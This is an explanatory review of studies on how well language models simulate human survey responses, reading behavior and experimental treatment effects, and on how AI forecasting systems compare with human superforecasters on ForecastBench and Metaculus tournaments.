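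GPT-5.4's predictions of how chief financial officers (CFOs) would answer a survey varied more when it had more information about each person. For *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), Graham, Harvey and Jha had the model play the CFO of a particular company on a particular date and rate the outlook for the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025. The survey's organizers never publish individual answers, so the model could not have memorized them. Among answers from the same quarter, the model's ratings had on average 0.75 of the human spread. The figure was only 0.26 for CFOs answering for the first time, and 0.90 when the researchers gave the model up to twelve of a person's past answers.

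Best guesses would behave the same way, because without a history the model has little reason to rate one executive's optimism far above another's. But Graham and colleagues found that the model's average rating varied too much from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of 9.5 against the executives' 6.7. The model may have reacted too strongly to economic news.

### What instruction tuning does to variety

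Best guesses explain less in SimBench, where models like Claude and GPT-4.1 state percentages for the whole group. Instruction tuning is a second cause there. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score on the most divisive questions.

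They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every option gets an equal share. The benefit disappeared at about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

Pretraining heavily penalizes a base model for giving low probability to something that people do write, so the model learns to cover the full range. In later training, a model can do well by always producing one highly rated answer. Hu and colleagues estimate that the resulting loss of variety lowers scores by 1.7 points on average. Tuning also adds 6.5 points in other ways, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better, for a net gain of 4.7.

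Part of the difference may come from how the researchers obtained the forecasts. They asked tuned models to state percentages but read base models' forecasts from next-word probabilities. When they used next-word probabilities for tuned models too, the scores were much lower, often far below 0. A tuned model's own answers may therefore vary little even when it can describe the variety in a population fairly well. Evaluators who want to know what a model can predict should ask it for the distribution of answers.

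Training on human data can restore much of the lost variety. In *Be.FM* (2025), Xie, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on records of economic games and other behavioral data. Across seven game roles, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the human distribution fell from 14.1 to 6.9 points. GPT-4o, which was stronger than Llama on many tasks at the time, averaged 22.2. Huang and colleagues later fine-tuned two models on about 649,000 examples. This improved the models' predictions of groups by 46 to 63 percent, but of individuals by only 4 to 12 percent.

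### Larger models and longer reasoning

SimBench scores generally rise with size, as these three families of instruction-tuned models show. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family | SimBench score by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8: −0.15; 70: 16.56; 405: 28.40 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7: 6.36; 14: 20.75; 32: 23.76; 72: 27.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 4: −1.91; 12: 18.62; 27: 18.33 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in model size adds roughly the same number of points, about 16 to 18 for Llama. Each further point requires more additional parameters than the last. The trend is not exact, and the largest Gemma model did no better than a Gemma model less than half its size.

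Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), while the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more reasoning effort. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by about a point and a half, but doing the same with DeepSeek-V3 barely changed its score. Hu and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning leads models to expect too much rationality from people who answer quickly and by rules of thumb. They tested only four models, all from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer models trained much more heavily to reason.

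Some results in BehaviorBench are similar. GPT-4.1, which does not use extended reasoning, came closest to the human distribution when predicting later rounds of games, with a distance of 6.9. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol had distances of 15.2 and 16.1. But both newer models were more accurate than GPT-4.1 on all three questionnaire tasks. GPT-5.4 also answered 95.6 percent of economics contest questions correctly, compared with 78.4 percent for GPT-4.1. When the models played the two-thirds-of-the-average game against records of human players, however, GPT-4.1 won 17 percent of the sessions and GPT-5.4 won 8 percent.

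Strong models can also be bad at imitating customers. Zhou and colleagues had models play the customer in 165 airline and retail conversations with an AI agent, then scored how closely the models matched real people in opening the conversation, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest, and the researchers attribute this to the models' helpful and agreeable manner.

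### What scaling improves and what it does not

Comparing commercial models cannot isolate the effect of size, because developers also change the data and training methods. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) therefore uses 85 base models with the same architecture and the same source of training text. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and training each one took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

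They tested the models on three tasks:

- **Opinions:** predict how groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey. Seven traits, including country, age, education and religiosity, define each group.
- **Behavior:** predict a participant's next choice in Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments.
- **Life changes:** predict how Americans answered a survey in 2019 from the answers they had given since 1986.

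For each level of computation, the researchers found the best balance between model size and amount of text. They then measured the loss, an error based on the probabilities the model gave to the human responses. The loss fell steadily on all three tasks as computation increased. The trend explained 85 percent of the variation in loss for opinions, 97 percent for behavior and 88 percent for life changes. These close fits use only the best model at each level of computation, so they are based on far fewer than 85 points.

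A lower loss does not always bring a useful gain in accuracy. Ziems and colleagues estimated how accuracy changes with loss, using 35 other base models with up to 70 billion parameters. For one learning experiment, they calculate that raising accuracy from 72 to 90 percent would take about 40 times more computation. For predicting life changes, the best model was 65 percent accurate, and raising that to 70 percent would take over 1,000 times more computation. They expect accuracy on this task to level off at 77 percent.

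These extrapolations are uncertain because they extend far beyond the models tested. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times more computation would bring the error for opinions in Myanmar from 0.48 to near zero, assuming that the error falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation. If the error instead falls by a fixed proportion, as in the power law they introduce at the start, the same slope would leave an error of about 0.16.

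Scale is also unlikely to help with at least a third of the behavior experiments. In one, people choose repeatedly among options whose rewards are related, so learning about one option tells them something about the others. Larger models were no better at predicting these choices. Gains in accuracy were also weak in studies of risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a safe amount to a gamble with a higher average payoff.

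The researchers then checked whether the models just needed relevant training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and tested them on five experiments where scaling had worked poorly. Larger models now did better on one, which involves differences in how much people value future rewards, but not on the other four, which include the related-rewards and gambling experiments. Predictions for two comparison experiments improved with size under the same training, so the method could detect a gain.

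Ziems and colleagues conclude that scale alone may not close the gap between models and people where the two use different shortcuts. Alternatively, some models may already have been near the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given how inconsistent people's choices are. The researchers note that the same person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next. Greater scale would not make such changes predictable. Repeating the gambles with the same people would show which explanation is right.

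### Why better text prediction can mean worse prediction of readers

In research on reading, the relationship between strength and accuracy has reversed. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. The test has three steps:

1. A model reads a text and assigns a probability to each word given the words before it.
2. Researchers fit a statistical model that explains people's reading times with a standard set of other factors.
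3. They add the language model's estimates and measure how much better the statistical model fits.

Until about 2022, language models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Oh and Linzen (2025) show in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that beyond a certain point, further gains in next-word prediction make predictions of reading times worse. They found this pattern in two datasets, one in which people pressed a key to reveal each word of a story or article, and one in which researchers tracked readers' eyes as they read newspaper editorials.

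Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to two kinds of memory. The first is memory of the training data. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a strong model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", but many readers never learned where he was born or have forgotten. A typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3's training text contains about 15 trillion. In an earlier analysis of reading times, models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the gap was wider for larger models.

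The second is memory of the text. Most language models can refer back to every earlier word in a long passage with no loss of detail. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict those words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Readers also stumble over sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. Models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep several interpretations open at once.

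Some experiments that weaken the models support this explanation. Models fit reading times better when they are trained on less text or have restricted access to earlier words, although at least one study found that a human-like fading memory made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts, which don't separate what readers already know from what they remember of the page. Oh and Linzen propose testing readers' knowledge of particular facts, then measuring how long those readers take to read about them.

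The reversal doesn't conflict with the gains from scale on surveys, because the two tests use the models differently. Ziems and colleagues score models on the probabilities they give to human responses. In the reading studies, a model predicts the text, and researchers use the probabilities it gives to words as a substitute for the reader's expectations. This works only when the words the model gives low probability also surprise the reader. A strong model asked directly how long people will look at "Tupelo" could account for the many who don't know Elvis was born there. To test whether stronger models predict readers better, evaluators would have to ask the models to forecast reading times and score the forecasts.

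### How closely does the ability follow general knowledge?

The correlation between predicting people and general benchmark performance varies widely. Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.939 between scores on SimBench and MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that predicting people and doing well on exams are almost the same ability. Ziems and colleagues found weaker correlations, from 0 to 0.85, between social prediction and general benchmark performance.

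Averaging explains part of the difference. SimBench's figure is for an overall score, while the range of 0 to 0.85 is for separate tasks. Suppose a model's score on each task is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated, task-specific part that varies just as much. General ability would then correlate at 0.71 with the score on a single task but at 0.98 with the average score on 20 tasks, because the task-specific parts largely cancel out. A very high overall correlation is therefore compatible with much weaker ones on individual tasks.

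The figure of 0.939 is also imprecise because it comes from only eight models. The usual approximation, which treats the models as independent, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.99. The figure was also the highest of the five correlations that Hu and colleagues calculated, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The lowest was 0.479, for a test of advanced mathematics. With eight models, its interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.88, so even the difference between the correlations for mathematics and general knowledge is uncertain.

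The studies also differ in the populations and models they tested. Ziems and colleagues tested only base models. General benchmark performance explained 60 percent of the differences in how well these models predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis and 8 percent for people in Myanmar. They also counted how often the names of each region's largest cities appeared in a sample of training text. General performance tended to be more closely linked to prediction in regions with more mentions (a rank correlation of 0.8). A generally better model appears to predict a population better only if its training text contains enough about that population.

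BehaviorBench shows a similar contrast among newer models. Calculated from the published scores of its 14 general-purpose models, the correlation between performance on the economics contest and accuracy on the third questionnaire task is 0.66. The correlation between contest performance and distance from the human distribution in first-round games is only 0.11, with models that did better in the contest very slightly further from people rather than closer.

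### What a rising or falling score says about capability

If a developer's next model scores higher on a broad set of surveys, and the training methods and prompts have not changed much, the most likely explanation is that it has more knowledge. But other changes can raise a score just as much. On SimBench, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21 and the instruction-tuned version scored 16.56, a difference about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in size. Both versions learned from the same original training text, though the researchers obtained their forecasts differently. OSim also caught up with frontier models on the SOUL-Index through specialized training, but it did not match them on theory-of-mind puzzles or BehaviorBench's questionnaires.

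A lower score is even weaker evidence that a model has become less capable. Its developer may have trained it to give a narrower range of answers, or its answers may have become more rational than those of the people it is predicting. In the reading studies, models that are better at predicting text fit the human data less well. Human responses are also predictable only up to a point, so a very strong model and a moderately strong one could get almost the same score.

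Evaluators can remove some of these ambiguities by asking every model for a full distribution over possible responses and by reporting surveys, games and individual predictions separately. Testing a base model alongside its tuned version would also help, with forecasts obtained the same way from both where possible. If both versions get better at predicting surveys from one generation to the next, added knowledge is a plausible cause, but if only the tuned version does, the tuning may explain the gain.

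## Can models predict the results of experiments on people?

A health department can learn from a survey how many people plan to get vaccinated, but not whether a reminder letter would raise that number. A model that could predict the treatment effects of such letters would help researchers choose which ones to test, and would help officials who have to decide without an experiment.

Treatment effects are harder to predict than survey answers, mainly because they are usually small compared with the differences among people. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, calculate that an effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score for individual predictions by only about 0.002. A model could therefore be good at predicting who gets vaccinated and still be wrong about how a letter affects vaccination.

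*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether models that simulate people's answers realistically also estimate treatment effects well. Li and Ji had three small models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 climate messages and exercises. The models' errors on individual answers were only 7 percent larger than those of two regressions fitted to human data, but their errors on treatment effects were more than twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers in the control group made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

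The models made their largest errors in predicting actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11, compared with 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. The models may therefore predict that a message that changes beliefs will also change behavior.

### From simulated answers to a treatment effect

Researchers usually derive a predicted effect in four steps:

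1. They write short profiles, giving details such as age, education and political party, that together resemble the population.
2. They give the model a profile, one version of the stimulus and a question such as "How likely are you to get vaccinated, from 0 to 100?", and record the answer.
3. They repeat this for every profile and for each version of the stimulus.
4. They average the answers for each version and subtract one average from the other.

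If the simulated people average 62 with the letter and 58 without it, the predicted effect is 4 points. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, write this as

τ_L = E[Y(T = 1, L) − Y(T = 0, L)]

Y is a respondent's answer, T is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, L marks answers that come from a language model, and E is the average over the simulated sample. The human effect, τ_H, is defined the same way but with real people's answers. The simulated and human effects can differ because the profiles don't resemble the population or because the model responds to the stimulus differently from people.

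A simulated respondent can answer once with the letter and once without it, with no memory of the other session. This removes the chance differences between groups that are unavoidable in real experiments. Adding simulated respondents makes the estimate of τ_L more precise but doesn't bring τ_L closer to τ_H.

### The 70-experiment test

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues applied this method to 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered all the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that came out well. Ashokkumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans responding to each version of the materials.

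*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review that also reanalyzes the data, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and measured effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the model's forecasts with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The model was fairly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

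GPT-4 might have read about some of the experiments during training, so Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff. The correlation remained high. GPT-4 could not have remembered these results, although it could have learned from earlier studies on similar questions. Several open-weight models, which anyone can download, also made predictions that correlated strongly with the results.

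An earlier test suggests that the ability appeared quickly. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and measured effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 0.87 for the averaged forecasts of 119 human experts. These results come from a single experiment, so they are little evidence of how well either model would do on others.

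The correlation for GPT-4's predictions fell to 0.39 on a second collection, which had 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy tests many treatments at once against the same outcome, for example dozens of messages meant to increase vaccination. Pooled expert forecasts did about equally well. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that treatments designed for the same purpose often have similar effects, so sampling error makes up more of the differences between their measured results. If the true effects and the sampling errors vary equally, even a perfect forecast of the true effects has an expected correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured ones.

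### Good rankings and inflated sizes

GPT-4 was much better at ranking treatments than at predicting how large their effects would be. Bickley reports that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't reveal such errors, because multiplying every forecast by two leaves it unchanged. Suppose that researchers test four messages and measure these effects, in percentage points:

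| Message | Measured effect | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The correlation is 1, and anyone who used the forecasts to choose the best message would choose correctly. But the mean squared error is 7.5, the same as for a forecast that no message has any effect.

GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study come close to this. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated hypotheses. The correlation was 0.81, yet the mean squared error was only 10 percent lower than that of always predicting zero. When Shao and colleagues shrank the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the error was 66 percent lower. The predictions therefore contained a good deal of information about the treatments,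 but using it required correcting their scale with measured effects from other experiments.

The review gives a calibration slope of 0.56 for the *Nature* study, which means that if GPT-4 predicts one treatment's effect will be 10 points larger than another's, the measured difference is about 5.6 points on average. But in the review's reanalysis of 1,678 comparisons from the 70 experiments, the predicted effect was larger than the measured one only 53 percent of the time. GPT-4 probably exaggerates more often than that, because sampling error can make even a negligible true effect look sizable. In another collection, of scenario experiments in psychology and management, the predicted effect was larger 68 percent of the time.

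Inflated predictions of an effect's size can lead researchers to plan experiments that are too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 390 people in each group. If the true effect is half as large, they need about 1,570 per group, and an experiment with 390 per group would detect it only 29 percent of the time.

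Even a prediction of the right size can be uninformative if the effect is small. Shao and colleagues counted a prediction as a match if a statistical test showed that it was within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always predicting zero would have matched 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments, since a simulation that ignored the treatments would have produced only about 1.6 such matches.

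### Tests with newer models

The most extensive evidence on recent models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the registration documents for economics studies, nearly all randomized, and asked them to predict the effects directly rather than simulate participants. The 1,459 questions come from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. Vivalt tested each model without internet access and only on results released after its training cutoff.

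All six models were eligible for 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Their mean squared errors, in squared standard deviations, were as follows:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
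| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47 percent lower than the error from always predicting zero, and its median miss was 0.053 SD. Sampling error in the experiments, which no model could avoid, accounted for about two-fifths of Astra's mean squared error on the questions for which Vivalt could estimate it. The top five models scored too closely, on too few papers, to be ranked with confidence.

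The predicted effects were much less exaggerated than in the *Nature* study, with calibration slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models. The improvement could come from the models or from asking for effects directly, and Vivalt's comparison doesn't separate the two. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time did so between 75 and 83 percent of the time.

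These results may not carry over to studies with vaguer plans. Vivalt favored detailed registrations and started with 14,103 possible questions, most of which did not match a unique number in the finished papers. Models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions.

Simulating participants can produce greatly inflated effects, even with a new model. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 15 studies. The model got the direction right in 79 percent of 42 comparisons, and its predicted effect sizes correlated at 0.54 with the human ones. But the predictions were off by 3.9 SD on average, and even an effect of 1 SD would be large in most social science. A likely reason is that simulated people tend to answer too much alike. The effect size is the difference between groups divided by the spread of the answers, so when the spread is too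 small, even a modest difference can produce a very large effect size.

Models can also underestimate effects. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate participants in two experiments that told people how widely others share their concern about climate change. The simulated participants' beliefs about what others think changed by 0.065 SD, compared with 0.351 SD among real people, so a correction that shrinks every prediction would have made this one worse.

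Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulations can also predict how groups decide after discussion. GPT-4o played the members of small groups discussing three foreign-policy problems, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated and human effects pointed in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Coin flips would match at least five 11 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence.

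In field experiments, researchers measure what people do in everyday settings. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that models predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments from the economics literature with 78 percent accuracy. The models were least accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

### Training on past experiments

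Developers could also train a model on the results of earlier experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They found that on studies left entirely out of training, their best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the human response distributions than the original model's.

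This is a substantial gain, but it concerns the distribution of answers. As Li and Ji found, more realistic answers don't guarantee more accurate treatment effects. Batistoni and colleagues add that much of the success of models trained on experiments comes from closely related studies. They also find that models with only about a billion parameters achieve much of the same success when trained on the same data.

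Batistoni and colleagues tested models on a harder task, predicting the effects of particular interventions in two field trials of COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. Among the Swedish participants set aside for testing, a payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

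Training the models on a fifth of the trial's participants brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but did not clearly improve the predicted effects. Across the five Swedish treatments, the models' typical (root mean squared) error was between 2.3 and 3.0 points, while predicting no effect gave an error of 2.3. The models had largely reproduced the differences in their training sample, including those due to chance.

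These trials were too small to rule out that the models had learned something useful about the effects, and the models were much weaker than those Vivalt tested. But averages over many experiments can hide failures like these, and someone planning a trial needs to know how well the model will predict the results of that trial.

### What earlier contests found

In Sweden, the fine-tuned models did predict which individuals would get vaccinated, but a regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did about as well. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar finding from an earlier and larger study, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 US families, with 12,942 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six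 outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction.

The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in hardship and grades, and about 5 percent or less in the other outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression with four predictors, so more complex methods evidently got little more out of these data. Other data or a larger sample might have helped, but some of what happens to a family over six years depends on events that no survey at age nine could record. Forecasts of experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they concern group averages.

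Choices between gambles are more predictable, and psychological theory has helped considerably in predicting them. In *A choice prediction competition* (2010), Erev, Ert and colleagues published the results of one set of experiments and challenged other researchers to predict the results of a second set, which used new problems drawn from the same distribution. A version of prospect theory won when participants read a description of the gambles. When participants had to learn the odds from experience, the best models assumed that people rely on small samples of past outcomes.

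*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) reports a later competition that covered both situations. Variants of BEAST, a model that combines expected values with small mental samples of possible outcomes, took the top places. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 competition whose winner used BEAST's predictions as inputs to a machine-learning algorithm. Theory can therefore make up for limited data, at least when the new problems resemble the old ones. The competitions did not test whether the same models could predict other kinds of responses, such as those to a vaccination message.

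In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives, including payments and appeals to social norms, would affect the effort of online workers who pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy.

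The experts as a group forecast the size of the effects better than nonexperts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Ranking thus seems to be easier for both people and GPT-4. Because averaging makes forecasts more accurate, a model that beats most individual experts may still do worse than their average.

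## What do forecasting tournaments show once models match the best humans?

Contests to predict experiments score forecasts against the measured results and compare models with experts. Tournaments about world events work the same way. If the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, forecasts are scored against the bank's decision. To judge how good a model's score is, organizers can compare it with the scores of skilled human forecasters, or of prices on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.

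A Brier score of 0.10 may be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so the organizers need something to compare scores against. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that such scores have an absolute meaning only when compared with those of groups whose abilities we understand intuitively, such as members of the public or CIA analysts.

Forecasts can still be scored after models overtake people, because an outcome such as a bank's decision settles the question regardless of who made the best forecast (leaving aside forecasts that alter events). Human forecasts may become less useful as a benchmark, because they go out of date and people who rely on AI for their forecasts no longer provide an independent comparison.

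### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually accurately in tournaments. ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

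On the main "tournament" leaderboard, entrants may use web search, combinations of models or any other aid. A separate baseline leaderboard tests models without tools.

The original *ForecastBench* study (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts in 2024 from 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public on 200 questions, and scored each group by its median forecast. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

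Newer models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy together. These estimates depend on a chain of comparisons. For example, GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so Bastani and colleagues could compare it with them only through other models whose questions overlapped.

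Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported the results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50 percent gets 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes an index of 70, which is what someone would get by giving a 70 percent chance to everything that happens and a 30 percent chance to everything that doesn't. It does not mean that the forecaster got 70 percent of the questions right.

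Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error after a reader objected. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which rewards exaggeration. But the leaderboard takes the square root only after averaging over many questions, so the ranking for either type of question is the same as under the Brier score, and an entrant has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating.

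### Likely parity in July 2026

In October 2025, the superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model on the leaderboard (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity a few months before that date. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

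The test of Cassi's system against the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favor about 41 percent of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it, because a real difference can go undetected in noisy data. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, and the institute counted them as indistinguishable from the superforecasters too.

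Models matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. These questions reward looking up large amounts of data and working out how often similar things have happened, which models do well. The institute considered market questions more important, and these often require judgment about unusual events. In July it reported that Cassi's AI system had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

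The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and that the statistical link to them weakens with time. It also said that the rankings could change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Leads can also disappear quickly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, but by mid-April only one still did.

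The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Alexander (2026) talked with people at the institute before posting *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19, and still cites the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

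Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects new human forecasts each time it compares people with AI. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI systems called bots answer a series of questions, and ten professional forecasters (Pros) answer some of them. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their accuracy on the site and their clear explanations. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them.

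Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that do best on the questions the Pros don't answer, so luck on the shared questions cannot help a bot get onto the team. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

For example, if the bots forecast 60 percent and the Pros 75 percent, the score is −22. A score of 0 means equal accuracy, and a negative average means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series. The table adds 95 percent confidence intervals from the spring analysis, and one for summer 2026 calculated from the p-value Wilson reports.

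| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3 percent. The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so there is no evidence that either team was better. But the summer result is less precise than the spring one, and either team could still have a moderate advantage.

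Individual Pros did better than this tie suggests. In combined rankings of people and bots, they took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Combining forecasts may help bots more than Pros. The best spring bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros could already see and discuss each other's forecasts, so each one's forecast probably included much of what the others knew.

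Parity also applies only to the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament, their team scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete alongside the site's human users. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in late August, including first. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

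### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects mainly that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in July 2024. The company adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas its own forecasters discuss and revise their predictions.

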